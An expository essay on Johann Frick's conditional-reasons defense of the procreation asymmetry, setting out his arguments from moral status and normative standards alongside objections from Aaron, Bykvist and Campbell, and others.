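# Johann Frick's conditional reasons defense of the procreation asymmetry

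## The procreation asymmetry and the problem of explaining it

The procreation asymmetry is a claim in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist and how many people will exist. It holds that we have strong moral reason not to create a life that would foreseeably not be worth living, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would be worth living. Suppose a couple know that any child of theirs would suffer terribly, with nothing to make up for it. Special circumstances aside, having that child would be a serious wrong. Now suppose the child would thrive. Many people think the couple may choose whether to have the child, and that the happiness the child would have had does not count morally against deciding not to.

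Johann Frick defends the asymmetry in his Harvard dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014), and in an article, *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). He proposes that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on those people existing. Earlier defenders could explain the asymmetry only with theories that had absurd implications about which child to have, and Frick tries to solve that problem.

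### Reasons and outcomes

Frick distinguishes two forms of the claim. The normative form is that the misery a future person would suffer gives us strong moral reason not to create that person, while the happiness a future person would enjoy gives us no moral reason to create them. The evaluative form is that adding a miserable life makes the world worse, other things equal, and adding a happy life does not make it better. ("Happy" and "miserable" are shorthand for "worth living" and "not worth living", on whatever theory of well-being is right.) Frick takes the normative form to be basic and holds that the evaluative form is true because of it.

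The words "just because" limit the claim to the value of the life to the person who lives it. There can still be other reasons to have a child, such as that it may delight its parents or grow up to cure a disease. Earl (2017), in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, narrows the claim further, to reasons that can ground a requirement, which leaves open whether creating a happy person might be praiseworthy. Weaker versions hold that happiness gives some reason to create a person but a much slighter one, or that it gives a reason only when the life would be exceptionally good. Frick mentions both and defends the unqualified claim.

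The idea goes back to Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), which answered the complaint that utilitarians must want as many happy children as possible. Narveson replied that a utilitarian duty always concerns the happiness of somebody in particular, and that a child is not happier for having been born, since there is no earlier or alternative state of the child to compare. He explained the duty not to have a miserable child by considering what it takes to breach a duty. I breach a duty to make everyone as happy as possible only if there is someone I have failed to make happy, and a child I never had is not such a person. But if I have a miserable child, someone suffers as a result, so I breach the duty to prevent suffering.

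McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, named the view "the Asymmetry", in a wording that allowed happiness to provide "no (or only a relatively weak)" reason. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, discusses a closely related view that he calls the intuition of neutrality, which holds that for a wide range of levels of well-being, adding a person is neither good nor bad in itself. He quotes Narveson's slogan, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people", and points out how strongly the intuition influences practice. When economists value road safety, they leave out the descendants of the people saved, even though the descendants' combined well-being is far greater than that of the people saved.

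Broome shares the intuition but rejects it. He compares two ways of adding the same person to a world, one at a modest level of well-being and the other at a higher level, both within the neutral range. If "neutral" means "exactly as good as not adding anyone", the two enlarged worlds must be equally good. But they contain the same people, and the second is better for the added person and worse for nobody. Neutrality over a range therefore cannot mean equal goodness, and Broome finds other faults with the looser readings. His target is the evaluative claim. He allows that a normative version might be defensible, and Frick starts from that possibility.

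### Do people share the intuition?

Frick offers no conclusive argument against those who think the happiness a person would have is a reason to create them. He thinks so many people find the asymmetry plausible that it hardly needs one. Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, tested this with American respondents recruited online. They read about a happy family with two children whose parents were undecided about a third, then classified various facts as an ethical reason for having the child, a reason against, or irrelevant. These included the fact that the child would have an especially good and happy life and the fact that it would have an especially bad one, not worth living. In a first study of 232 people, 74.1 percent counted both facts as relevant and only 12.5 percent gave the asymmetrical answer. In a second study of 186 people, which used a nine-point scale, the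 figures were 74.7 and 15.1 percent.

Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that these answers do not show what they seem to. Respondents may have been counting benefits to others, since a happy child is a joy to its family. Undecided parents presumably worry about illness or about neglecting the children they have, and news that the child will be happy removes some of those worries. The child's happiness may also offset a reason against having the child without being a reason in favor, a distinction Frick relies on. For respondents with any of these thoughts, "reason in favor" was the only sensible answer available. Aaron also notes that when Spears gave each respondent a single quality of life between 0 and 10, the share who counted it in favor of having the child never rose above roughly 47 percent, even for the best lives.

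Spears had tried to address the worry about benefits to others in a further experiment with 264 people. He told half of them that everyone else would be equally well off either way, but this made no difference. In *Reply to Aaron*, Spears (2022) asks whether something that takes so much philosophical care to isolate is a pre-theoretical intuition at all. That seems a fair question, though a confounded survey does not settle it.

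In a later experiment that did not involve a family, reported in *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 157 people to imagine adding one person to a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral. On a seven-point scale with 4 as "equally good", adding an extremely happy person averaged 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one 3.08, almost equally far from the midpoint. This result bears on the evaluative form of the claim and not directly on reasons. Still, Frick cannot safely assume that people accept the asymmetry, so it matters more whether anyone can explain it.

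### Two objections to answer

Any defense, Frick argues, has to meet two challenges if it is not to look ad hoc.

According to the Objection from Benefit, defenders of the asymmetry must explain why we have moral reason to benefit existing people, for instance by saving their lives, but no similar reason to benefit future people by creating them. One possible reply, from Narveson, is that existence cannot be better for someone than never existing, because if they never existed there would be nobody for whom things were worse. Frick grants that this may be right but thinks it doesn't help. Following later work by McMahan, he points out that existence can be good for a person in a non-comparative sense, when the good things in their life more than make up for the bad. McMahan calls such goods "existential" benefits, as opposed to the "ordinary" benefits that go to people who exist anyway. Defenders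 of the asymmetry must then explain why only ordinary benefits give us moral reasons.

The Objection from Symmetry is that if existence being bad for a person counts against creating them, it is unclear why existence being good for them doesn't count in favor.

Frick thinks we cannot answer both at once by saying that reasons not to harm are generally stronger than reasons to benefit. Our reasons against creating a miserable life seem just as weighty as our reasons against making an existing life miserable. The difference arises only with happiness, where benefits to existing people matter a good deal and the benefit of being created supposedly doesn't matter at all. A general priority of harm over benefit would weaken both our reasons to benefit existing people and our reasons to create happy ones, so it would not explain the difference between them.

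### Four theories and two cases

Frick uses a pair of cases to set out the harder test, a problem that Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

In the Same-Person Case, a woman has already conceived. If she has a simple procedure with no downsides during pregnancy, her child will have a very happy life; otherwise, the same child will have a moderately happy one. In the Non-Identity Case, a woman has decided to have a child but has not yet conceived. Depending on when she conceives, she will have either X, who would be moderately happy, or a different child, Y, who would be very happy. Choosing Y has no downsides for her.

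Almost everyone agrees that the first woman should have the procedure and that the second should choose Y. Yet if the second woman has X, she makes nobody worse off. X has a life well worth living and could not have had a better one, because the alternative was for Y to exist instead. Parfit held that there is no moral difference between two such cases when the effects are equally large. Frick needs only the weaker claim that the second woman's reason to choose Y is strong and comparable to the first woman's reason to have the procedure.

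Suppose, purely for illustration, that the moderately happy life has a value of 40 and the very happy life 80. Totalism, the view that an outcome is better the greater its total of well-being minus ill-being and that we have reason to increase that total, gives the right answer in both cases: 80 beats 40, whoever has it. It also condemns creating miserable lives. But a totalist must regard creating a child at 40, where otherwise there would be no child, as a gain of 40, and so as something we have just as much reason to do as raising an existing person's well-being by 40. The second half of the asymmetry is lost. (Totalism also leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that enough lives barely worth living can outweigh a smaller population of very happy ones.)

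The obvious repair is to stop counting some people. Presentists count only those who exist now. Frick's example is David Heyd, who confines moral standing to the generation making the choice. On that view a possible child's happiness gives no reason to create it, as the asymmetry requires, but its misery gives no reason against creating it either, which contradicts the first half of the asymmetry. Presentists also can't count X's 40 or Y's 80. Frick thinks presentism fails even in the Same-Person Case, because the child does not yet exist.

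Actualists count only people who live at some time, past, present or future. In Earl's version, a person whose existence depends on our choice is merely possible until we create them, so actualism fails to explain the first half of the asymmetry, just as presentism does. Parfit had described and rejected a more promising version, in which who is actual depends on what happens given the act. This version supports both halves, because if I create a miserable child, the child exists and I have done something bad for it, whereas if I fail to create a happy child, there is nobody for whom my choice was bad.

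The problem is that whether an act is wrong now depends on whether you perform it. Frick illustrates this with the Actualist's Dilemma, in which you must choose between two options. Option 1 creates a person, J, whose whole life is 25 years of agony. Option 2 creates a different person, K, who suffers in the same way for 50 years. You should plainly choose Option 1. But if you do, J is actual and your act was bad for J, while Option 2 would have been bad only for K, who never exists and so doesn't count. You should therefore have chosen Option 2. If you choose Option 2 instead, K counts and J doesn't, so you should have chosen Option 1. In an ordinary moral dilemma every option is wrong, but here whichever option you choose is wrong and the other would have been right. You can never weigh J's 25 years of agony against K's 50, because J and K are never both actual.

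Actualism has a similarly odd implication for happy lives. Once I have created a happy person, that person is actual, so it becomes true that not creating them would have been wrong. In the Non-Identity Case, if the woman has X, actualism gives no ground for criticizing her, because X has no complaint and the 80 that Y would have had is irrelevant, since Y never lives.

Asymmetrical necessitarianism avoids the dilemma. Ben Bradley formulated this view without endorsing it. Call people "necessary" if they will exist whatever we choose. The strength of our welfare-related reason to do something is then proportional to what Bradley calls its N-utility:

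N-utility = positive welfare of necessary people − negative welfare of everyone

J's 25 years and K's 50 both count as negative welfare, so Option 1 is better. Creating a miserable child lowers N-utility and creating a happy one leaves it unchanged, which again gives both halves of the asymmetry. In the Same-Person Case the child will exist either way, so 80 is better than 40. In the Non-Identity Case, however, neither X nor Y is necessary, so both options score zero for the child's happiness and the woman has no reason to prefer Y. Another weakness, which Frick does not press, is that the formula counts everyone's misery but only some people's happiness, without justifying the difference. Anyone moved by the Objection from Symmetry will want that justification.

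Narveson had already faced the same problem, and by 1978 he was trying to rescue a theory that counts only good and bad effects on people. He added a proviso that people who can choose which child to have should have the happier one. McMahan objected that nothing in the theory supports the proviso, since no one is worse off if the parents ignore it.

Frick thinks that totalism's rivals dispute the wrong part of it. Totalists hold that well-being matters in only one way, by giving us an unconditional reason to bring about the state of affairs that contains it, whether by helping someone who exists or by creating someone new. Presentists, actualists and necessitarians mostly keep that assumption and argue about whose well-being matters. They must then say either that the possible child's happiness counts, which gives us a reason to create the child, or that it doesn't, which leaves no reason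 to create Y rather than X. Frick discusses three representative rivals and doesn't claim to cover them all, so his diagnosis is a conjecture about why such theories fail, not a proof that every one of them must. He recommends accepting that everyone's well-being matters, including Y's, and asking whether it gives us a reason to bring more of it into the world or a reason that applies only on the condition that there is someone to have it.

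## Why reasons to benefit someone depend on that person existing

Frick rejects an assumption he calls "teleology", which is that the only fitting response to something good is to promote it, so that as much of it exists as possible. His example of a teleologist is G. E. Moore, who held that good things are things that ought to exist and that the right act is the one whose results contain the most good. For a teleologist, all moral reasons are state-regarding, meaning that they are reasons to bring about a state of affairs because of the value it contains.

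A teleologist must then accept what Frick calls the Transfer Thesis. According to this thesis, if we have reason to increase any value F among beings who already exist, we also have reason to increase it by creating new beings who have F, since both bring more F into the world. If F is well-being, the thesis implies that the second half of the asymmetry is false.

Frick's first objection to teleology is that it misunderstands how people matter. He argues that nobody can promote a particular person. We can only promote something abstract, such as a property, by bringing about more instances of it. Love, respect and care are attitudes to particular individuals, and teleology gives them only a marginal role. And if a person matters only as a place where well-being occurs, anyone else with the same amount could replace them without loss. Frick adds that promoting happy lives instead of well-being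 doesn't help, because one happy life could still replace another.

This criticism of totalism, which many people find attractive, does not count against the Transfer Thesis. Suppose someone holds that each person's well-being matters separately, for that person's own sake. If they can save only one of two strangers, they will think that something irreplaceable is lost with the other, even though the total is the same whichever one they save. They can consistently add that a possible child's happiness is a reason to have the child, for the child's sake. Frick describes such a view in a footnote, the Wide Total Principle, which Parfit discussed. On this principle, we have reason to give people the greatest total of benefits, counting the benefit of being brought into existence. Frick concedes that it avoids some of totalism's problems. So the charge that totalists treat people as interchangeable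 gives us a reason to reject totalism, but Frick needs a separate argument for preferring his view to the Wide Total Principle.

### Justice and promises

Frick considers values other than well-being, for which the Transfer Thesis looks much less plausible. We have strong reasons to treat one another justly, but Frick thinks it would be absurd to create people so that they can treat one another justly too. In his view, the demands of justice come from other people, who have the standing to ask that we justify our shared institutions to them. The world is better when we meet those demands, but only because we had reason to meet them. If justice were something to promote, no society could be perfectly just even in principle, since adding a few more just people would always be an improvement. He thinks the same is true of liberty, equality, honesty, gratitude and many other values.

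Frick's closest parallel to procreation is promising. If I know that I won't be able to keep a promise, I have a reason not to make it, but knowing that I can keep it is no reason to make it. I may have other reasons to make it, such as wanting to prove that I can be trusted. Frick explains this by saying that when I promise you something, I give you a right to a certain future action of mine, and my reason to perform the action comes from your having that right. Until I promise, nobody has the right, so I have nothing to honor. He describes promising as "creating" a promisee, and calls reasons of this kind bearer-dependent ("bearer-regarding" in the 2020 article) because they derive from a particular individual and are conditional on that individual's existence.

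Frick argues that having a child has the same structure as making a promise. Once a child exists, we have reason to make the child's life go well. If we know we could not do so, we have reason not to have the child, but knowing that we could is not a reason to have one, just as being reliable is not a reason to make promises.

The parallel between promising and procreation is not exact, because you already exist when I promise you something, and my promise creates only your right. Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, points to a more damaging difference. Suppose you are going to bring a friend some cookies. Promising to do so beforehand is usually no better or worse than simply turning up with them. Breaking a promise, however, is bad, either in itself or because it disappoints people and erodes trust. If keeping a promise adds nothing and breaking one makes things worse,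 a teleologist can explain the promising asymmetry without conditional reasons. When a promise does add something, for example because the prospect of your visit would brighten a friend's terrible morning, we do have a reason to make it. A happy life adds a great deal that is good for the person living it, so this explanation does not carry over to procreation.

Aaron argues that teleologists can say injustice is bad but just treatment has no positive value, as with promises. Or, like many utilitarians, they can hold that justice matters only through what it contributes to well-being. The claim that we have no reason to create people who would treat each other justly is then an instance of the claim in dispute, so it can't be used as evidence for it. He compares this to arguing that we have no reason to plant beautiful flowers on the grounds that we have no reason to plant tulips. He also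 compares creating lives with extending them. We have reason to give a happy person more years because those years would be happy, but no reason to give a just person more years merely so that they can go on treating people justly. The puzzle about well-being was why we should add happy years to an existing life but need not create a happy life. With justice we have no reason to do either, so the example cannot make the puzzle about well-being less strange.

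A defender of Frick could ask why a kept promise should be worth nothing. If the teleologist's only ground is that we have no reason to make promises just to keep them, then facts about reasons explain facts about value, which is the order of explanation Frick favors. This reply is a reconstruction, and it helps Frick little, because Aaron claims only that the promising asymmetry is no evidence against teleology. That claim is compatible with Frick's explanation of promising being correct. Aaron also grants that Frick may have meant the analogies less ambitiously. On a modest reading, they show that the Transfer Thesis is not true of everything we value, so totalists need some special ground for applying it to well-being. But totalists can answer that happiness is good for the person who has it, which brings back the Objection from Benefit.

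The comparison with promises also has an unwelcome implication. From the promissory point of view, breaking a promise is bad, but keeping one is no better than never having made it. If people were like that, the most that could be said for a flourishing life would be that nobody had failed the person living it. Frick rejects this. He accepts that existing with a good life is good for the person who has it, and his case against totalism is that people matter in their own right. One can add in his defense that he takes only a structure of reasons from promising, and that something can have great worth without its worth being a reason to make more of it. This answers the charge that he gives people no value. But he must still say that how good a life would be for the person living it is no reason at all to create that person, and the comparison with promises won't make this more plausible to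 anyone who doubts it.

Li, in *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons*, finds similar patterns in desire and belief. Mary is wondering whether to try a drug that would leave her with an intense desire for it every morning, though Li stipulates that the desire would not be unpleasant if frustrated. If Mary could not afford a steady supply, she has a reason not to try the drug, but if a dealer would supply her for free indefinitely, that alone is no reason to try it. Jane is looking at a book about how much a cloud weighs, a subject she knows nothing about, and she knows she will believe whatever it says. If the book is wrong, she has a reason, as far as her beliefs are concerned, not to buy it, but if it is right, that alone is no reason to buy it.

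Li explains all of these cases with the Foreseen Value Asymmetry, a principle that works together with theories, such as actualism, on which what is better depends on what we actually do. According to the principle, if doing an act would make things worse, I have a reason against it even if I never do it. But if an act would make things better only if I actually do it, that gives me no reason to do it. The principle thus avoids a serious fault in the actualism that Parfit rejected, which made my reasons depend on what I end up doing. Li argues that justifying an act by reasons that exist only because we performed it would be a kind of money laundering, whereas there is nothing suspicious about an act that generates reasons against itself.

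If these cases are convincing, the procreation asymmetry seems to be part of a wider pattern, and Frick was right to look for one. But the cases do not support his explanation of that pattern. Li sets that explanation aside because desires and beliefs, unlike persons, cannot have rights or dignity. If a single explanation covers all three domains, it cannot be the moral status of persons. Aaron's objection also arises here. He imagines giving someone who cannot scratch her own nose a desire to have it scratched, and then scratching it. He doubts that this adds anything good, and one could say the same of Mary's satisfied craving.

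### The argument from moral status

With the analogies in doubt, Frick's case rests on an argument about well-being itself, which distinguishes two senses of "matters". When we say it matters that something happens, such as a famine ending, we mean that it is not morally indifferent whether it happens. When we say that a particular person matters, we mean that it is not morally indifferent how that person fares and how others treat them, and that we have reason to act out of consideration for their interests, rights and claims. Totalists explain the importance of people by the good states of affairs they contribute to. Frick thinks instead that people's well-being matters because people matter.

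Now let S be a possible person and w a way the world could go in which it is not the case that S is happy. That could be because S exists in w and is unhappy, or because S never exists there at all. When is it a matter of moral concern? Slightly condensed, the argument runs as follows:

1. It is a matter of moral concern only if it matters that S has well-being.
2. It matters that S has well-being just if, and because, S matters.
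3. S matters just if, and because, S has moral status, and S has moral status because of certain properties of S.
4. S has properties in w only if S exists in w.
5. So it is a matter of moral concern that S is not happy in w only if S exists in w.
6. If we had a moral reason to create S just because S would be happy, failing to act on it would be a matter of moral concern.
7. But if we fail to create S, S does not exist, and by step 5 the missing happiness is not a matter of moral concern. So we have no such reason.

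This lets Frick answer the Objection from Benefit, the challenge to explain why benefits to existing people give us moral reasons but the benefit of being created does not. He doesn't have to deny that being created can be good for someone. If I could help someone who will exist anyway but don't, there is a person whose lack of happiness matters, whereas if I don't create a happy person, no such person exists.

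Frick supports step 2 with his objections to totalism. Someone who thinks of people as containers for well-being will reject this step, but supporters of the Wide Total Principle can accept it, since they too want to benefit people for their own sake. Step 3 leaves open which properties give someone moral status. Frick thinks a person has it because they have a good and are capable of having reasons and choosing ends, but he points out that his argument doesn't depend on this view. Step 4 is hard to deny for properties like those.

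The problem lies in the move from step 5 to step 7. Suppose I could create S with a happy life but don't. Frick points out that the resulting world contains nobody whose lack of happiness could concern us. Defenders of reasons to create happy people can agree, but reply that what counted in favor of creating S was how things would have gone for S in the other world, where S exists, is happy and has full moral status. On this view, failing to create S is a matter of moral concern because I passed up that world. Steps 1 to 5 don't rule this out. To rule it out, Frick has to assume that a reason of beneficence always consists in avoiding a situation that someone in it could lament.

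### Reasons against a world and reasons in a world

The same difficulty arises when we apply the argument to misery. Suppose I decide not to have a child who would have suffered terribly. The child then does not exist, so it has no properties and therefore no moral status. If we cannot regret missing happiness when nobody exists who lacks it, we cannot welcome missing misery either. The argument therefore implies that I had no reason to avoid creating the child. That would contradict the first half of the asymmetry, which almost everyone accepts.

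Frick deals with this in note 38 of the 2020 article by distinguishing reasons *against* a world from reasons we have *in* a world. Suppose S never exists in world w1, is miserable in w2, and is happy in w3. Frick holds that S can give me a reason against bringing about a world only if S exists in that world. S therefore gives me no reason against w1, however happy S would have been in w3, but can give me a reason against w2. I can also have that reason in w1, where I have rightly decided not to create S.

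Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, argue that Frick can explain the asymmetry only by appealing to a further asymmetry, which he leaves unexplained. An earlier version of their paper, in the collection *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*, edited by Roussos and Bowman (2021), sets out the reasoning. Frick says that our reasons to benefit people derive from those people and are *therefore* conditional on their existence. But the reason not to create a miserable person cannot depend on that person actually existing. If it did, it would disappear whenever I acted on it, and Frick would be back with the actualism he rejects. He avoids this in note 38 by letting S supply a reason in a world where S never exists. But then he can no longer infer that a reason depends on S actually existing because it derives from S. He also has to explain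 why S cannot supply a reason in w1 in favor of w3, since S has moral status in w3 just as in w2.

The phrase "conditional on existence" can therefore mean two things. If it means that S must actually exist, we have no reason to create happy people who never exist, but the reason against creating a miserable person also no longer applies once we act on it, because that person never exists. If it means only that S must exist in the world the reason is about, the condition holds for both the miserable S of w2 and the happy S of w3. To keep the reason against creating the miserable S without also having a reason to create the happy S, Frick must add that individuals can give us reasons against worlds they would exist in but never reasons for them, which is very close to the asymmetry itself.

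Frick's writings contain part of a reply. He never set out to refute people who reject the asymmetry, so he can fairly say that he is explaining it to those who already find it plausible. But an explanation that assumes the asymmetry is not much use to them either.

The rest of the argument has to be reconstructed. One could hold that people who matter have claims on us, and that beneficence is a response to those claims. I have failed someone in w2 but no one in w1, whether the alternative to w1 was w2 or w3. If all our reasons of beneficence are reasons not to fail anyone, both halves of the asymmetry follow. We would still owe existing people a good deal, since someone I could easily have made happier has a complaint against me. The view is coherent and has some appeal, but a critic will ask why failing to meet a claim should count against creating the person who holds it when meeting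 one does not count in favor. Frick's notion of a normative standard, which he introduces next, has this same asymmetry, and he admits that relying on it directly would beg the question. He says that the argument from moral status is "indispensable" for that reason. If that argument contains the same assumption, as Bykvist and Campbell maintain, it begs the question too.

### Acting for someone's sake

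Aaron comes to a similar conclusion by asking what it is to act for someone's sake. He reads Frick as arguing that our reasons of beneficence are reasons to act for people's sake, and that we cannot create a happy person for that person's sake but can avoid creating a miserable person for theirs. Acting for someone's sake might just mean acting because of what is good or bad for them, rather than what is good from the point of view of the universe. Then, as McMahan suggested to Aaron in correspondence, we can create a happy person for their sake too, because that would be good for them. Or it might require that the person exists, as when I do something for a friend's sake. But then it seems that not creating a miserable person cannot be for their sake either.

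Aaron considers a reply on Frick's behalf. Frick formulates our procreative reasons as reasons to make true the conditional "if I create a person, I make that person's life worth living." The second clause is about a person whose existence the first clause assumes, so perhaps I can comply for that person's sake in the more demanding sense. If the person would certainly be miserable, I can comply only by not creating them. If they would certainly be happy, I comply whatever I do, so I have no reason to create them. Aaron grants all this for the sake of argument, then constructs a parallel reason to make it *false* that if I create a person, I fail to make that person happy. A conditional of this kind is false only when its first part is true and its second part false, so I can comply only by creating someone and making them happy. If Frick's conditional concerns people's sake, so does this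 one. Accepting both gives us a reason to create happy people as well as a reason not to create miserable ones. We cannot reject the parallel reason merely because it conflicts with the asymmetry, since Frick was supposed to be supporting the asymmetry.

Aaron has since defended the asymmetry in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem* (2023). He argues from the premise that we have moral reason to prevent what is bad for individuals but no moral reason to promote what is good for them. He counts a life that falls short of its potential as a misfortune for the person living it, so his theory can still explain why we have reason to make existing people happier. The theory's drawback is that it gives us no direct reason to benefit anyone, even a friend. On this theory, we should add happy years to a friend's life only because the life would fall further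 short of its potential without them. Frick, by contrast, writes of reasons to confer benefits on people once they exist. But if those reasons rest on a requirement not to fail anyone, his view is closer to Aaron's than his wording suggests.

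## Moral standards and the choice of whom to create

Frick still has to explain why a child's misery counts against creating it, and why a woman should choose the happier of two possible children. To do this, he introduces the normative standard, a test that applies to only some of the outcomes an agent can bring about.

Every standard has a ground, which is whatever gives it its force. The standard's scope is the set of outcomes in which that ground exists at some time. Each outcome within the scope either satisfies the standard or fails it. We have a standard-regarding reason to avoid outcomes that fail it, but not outcomes that satisfy it or fall outside its scope.

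In Frick's clearest example, which is not a moral one, anyone who climbs Mount Everest needs a working oxygen mask, but anyone who stays in the flatlands does not. Lacking a working mask is a reason for me not to climb, but having one is not by itself a reason to climb. Procreation follows the same pattern. If I create a person S, the standard of S's well-being applies, and it is grounded in S, a being with moral status. A life worth living satisfies the standard and a miserable life fails it. If I never create S, the standard does not apply.

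This covers both halves of the asymmetry, but only because failing a standard counts against an outcome while meeting one does not count in its favor, so Frick needs the argument from moral status first.

### The Threshold Requirement

Frick next expresses these reasons in a more familiar form, as conditional reasons. There are two kinds:

- Narrow scope: if I do p, I have reason to do q.
- Wide scope: I have reason to (if I do p, do q).

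I have a narrow-scope reason to do q only once I do p. With a wide-scope reason, I already have a reason to make the conditional "if I do p, then I do q" true, and I can comply either by doing q or by not doing p.

Frick's basic principle, the Threshold Requirement, has wide scope. It says that I have a moral reason to make it true that, if I create a new person, that person's life is at least worth living. That is, I have reason to avoid the combination of creating someone and their life not being worth living.

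On a narrow reading, I would acquire a reason to make the child's life worth living only by creating the child. If the child had a disease such as Tay-Sachs, which nobody can relieve or make up for, I would then have a reason to do something impossible. Frick is unsure how much this matters, because he takes no stand on whether we can have reason to do what we cannot do. He thinks the decisive problem is that if all my reasons concerning the child's well-being begin only when I create the child, I have no such reason to avoid creating a miserable child, so this reading cannot explain the first half of the asymmetry.

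The wide reading has its own difficulty, since a reason to make a conditional true does not obviously yield a reason to do anything in particular. Similarly, it is necessary that if there is water in the glass, there is something in the glass. But even if there is water in the glass, it doesn't follow that there is necessarily something in it. Some philosophers favor wide-scope principles about means and ends precisely because these principles block this sort of inference. Otherwise, merely having an evil end would give me a reason to take the means to it.

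Frick therefore adapts two narrower rules from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan. Here R(...) means "I have reason to make it the case that ..." and U(...) means "it is true that ..., and I can no longer change this".

- Rule 1: from R(if p, then q) and U(p), infer R(q).
- Rule 2: from R(if p, then q) and U(not q), infer R(not p).

These rules don't give people reasons to pursue evil ends. Frick argues that anyone who can still decide whether to take the means can also give up the end, so Rule 1 never applies.

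The first half of the asymmetry now follows. Suppose S would have an incurable condition that makes any life S could have miserable.

1. R(if I create S, S has a life worth living), by the Threshold Requirement.
2. U(S does not have a life worth living), because S will either be miserable or never exist.
3. R(I do not create S), from 1 and 2 by Rule 2.

Unlike an actualist's reason, this one does not depend on whether I go on to create S.

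Now suppose S would be happy.

1. R(if I create S, S has a life worth living), as before.
2. I can still create S or not, so U(I create S) is false.
3. If I did create S, S would have a life worth living, so U(S does not have a life worth living) is false too.
4. Neither rule applies, and the Threshold Requirement yields no reason to create S.

Once S exists, U(I create S) becomes true. Rule 1 then gives me a reason to make S's life worth living, which is why parents have reasons to look after the children they have.

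The wide reading does not remove the Tay-Sachs difficulty entirely. Suppose I have already created a child who will inevitably be miserable. Rule 1 then gives me a reason to make the child's life worth living, and Rule 2 gives me a reason not to have created the child, but I can do neither. Frick can accept this because he doesn't assume that reasons are limited to what we can do. He needs a reason that I can act on before I create the child, and the wide reading supplies one.

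### Bykvist and Campbell on the derivation

Bykvist and Campbell argue that the wide-scope principle does not help to explain the asymmetry. In the earlier version of their paper, they accept that the derivation of the first half works, though they think it proves slightly too much. If S's life would be neutral, meaning neither good nor bad for S overall, it would not be worth living, so Rule 2 gives me a reason not to create S. But nothing seems to count against creating a neutral life. They suggest an easy fix, requiring only that the life be at least neutral.

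Their objection to the second derivation is more serious. Frick needs to show that a person's happiness gives us no reason to create them, but the derivation shows only that no such reason follows from the Threshold Requirement. A law against parking on the sidewalk does not imply that you may park in the road, since there may be other laws. Frick cannot solve this problem by adding that the Threshold Requirement is our only welfare-based reason in procreation, because he later introduces others.

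Frick could instead add the premise that all such reasons come from a short list of principles, none of which favors creating a happy person over creating nobody. The derivation would then be valid. But anyone who thinks we have reasons to create happy people will reject the list, and Frick would have to defend it with the argument from moral status. So the formal apparatus gives that argument no extra support.

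Bykvist and Campbell also ask what happens when I create a happy person. I have a reason to make it true that if I create someone, their life is worth living, and creating a happy person does this. The reason must be strong, because it is the same reason that counts against creating miserable people. But I would comply with it equally well by creating nobody. I then seem to face a "delightful dilemma", with a strong reason in favor of each option, which is not what defenders of the asymmetry meant.

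One could reply for Frick that a reason I satisfy whatever I do can't favor one option over another. Bykvist and Campbell suggest a way to build this into the principle by making the reason contrastive, so that I have a reason to make the conditional true rather than false. If the only child I could have would be happy, I can't make the conditional false, so the principle doesn't apply. If the child would be miserable, having the child would make the conditional false, so the principle applies and counts against having the child. This avoids the dilemma, but a principle that doesn't apply to a choice can't imply that there is no reason to create the happy child, and Bykvist and Campbell think Frick still needs a principle with that implication.

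### When one life would be better than another

The Threshold Requirement is also too weak to deal with the Same-Person Case, in which a pregnant woman can make her child happier. The child's life is worth living either way, so both choices meet the requirement. Frick therefore allows that outcomes can satisfy a standard to different degrees.

Suppose I have promised to pick you up at the station at noon. I break my promise if I am very late, but if I am only a minute late, I may have done well enough to count as keeping it, though arriving on time would be better still. Oxygen masks also differ in quality. Suppose the rudimentary kind Edmund Hillary could have used in 1953 would just meet my needs on a climb. If I had no other mask, its limitations would be no reason to stay at home. If I could also take a modern mask, I would have a reason to take that one instead, but no matter how good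 it was, it would give me no reason to climb.

Frick generalizes from these examples with his Principle of Greater Satisfaction. If I am going to bring about one of two outcomes to which the same standard applies, I have a reason to choose the one that satisfies it to a higher degree. This reason is merely contrastive. If I am going to climb, I have a reason to take the modern mask rather than the old one, but this is not a reason to climb with the modern mask rather than not climb at all.

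For procreation, the principle implies the Maximization Requirement. Suppose I could create the same person at either of two levels of well-being, and their life would be worth living at both. If I am to create that person at all, I have a contrastive reason to choose the higher level. I can keep a promise completely, but the standard of well-being has no upper limit, so I always have some reason to make my child better off if I can. Frick allows that this reason may weaken as the child's life gets better, so that other considerations outweigh it more easily.

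The Maximization Requirement cannot solve the Non-Identity Case, in which a woman can have either of two different children. Each child grounds a separate standard, so having the less happy child does not satisfy either child's standard less well than having the happier one would. Frick thinks parents who meet both the Threshold and the Maximization Requirements have not wronged their child by creating it. If the woman's choice is wrong, it must be for some other reason.

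Frick therefore adds the Principle of Standard Selection. Suppose I must choose between two outcomes in which different standards of the same kind apply. If one outcome satisfies its standard to a higher degree than the other, and all else is equal, I have a contrastive reason to bring it about. For example, I could make a promise to one person and keep it well enough, or make the same kind of promise to someone else and keep it perfectly. He thinks I have a reason to make the second promise rather than the first, even though I am free to make neither.

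Applying this to possible people gives the Selection Requirement. Suppose I can create either of two people whose lives would be worth living, and one would be happier than the other. If I am going to create anyone, I have a contrastive reason to create the happier one.

### An example with four options

Suppose I can create one of three people, M, X or Y, or nobody. Lifetime well-being would be −30 for M, 40 for X and 90 for Y, where zero is a neutral life. The table shows which reasons arise when only some of these options are available, and when I can choose between two levels of well-being for X.

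| Options | Reasons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| M at −30, or nobody | A reason not to create M | Threshold Requirement and Rule 2 |
| X at 40, or nobody | None either way | |
| Y at 90, or nobody | None either way | |
| M at −30, or X at 40 | A reason not to create M, and none against creating X | Threshold Requirement and Rule 2 |
| X at 40, or X at 90 | A reason to create X at 90 rather than at 40 | Maximization Requirement |
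| X at 40, or Y at 90 | A reason to create Y rather than X | Selection Requirement |

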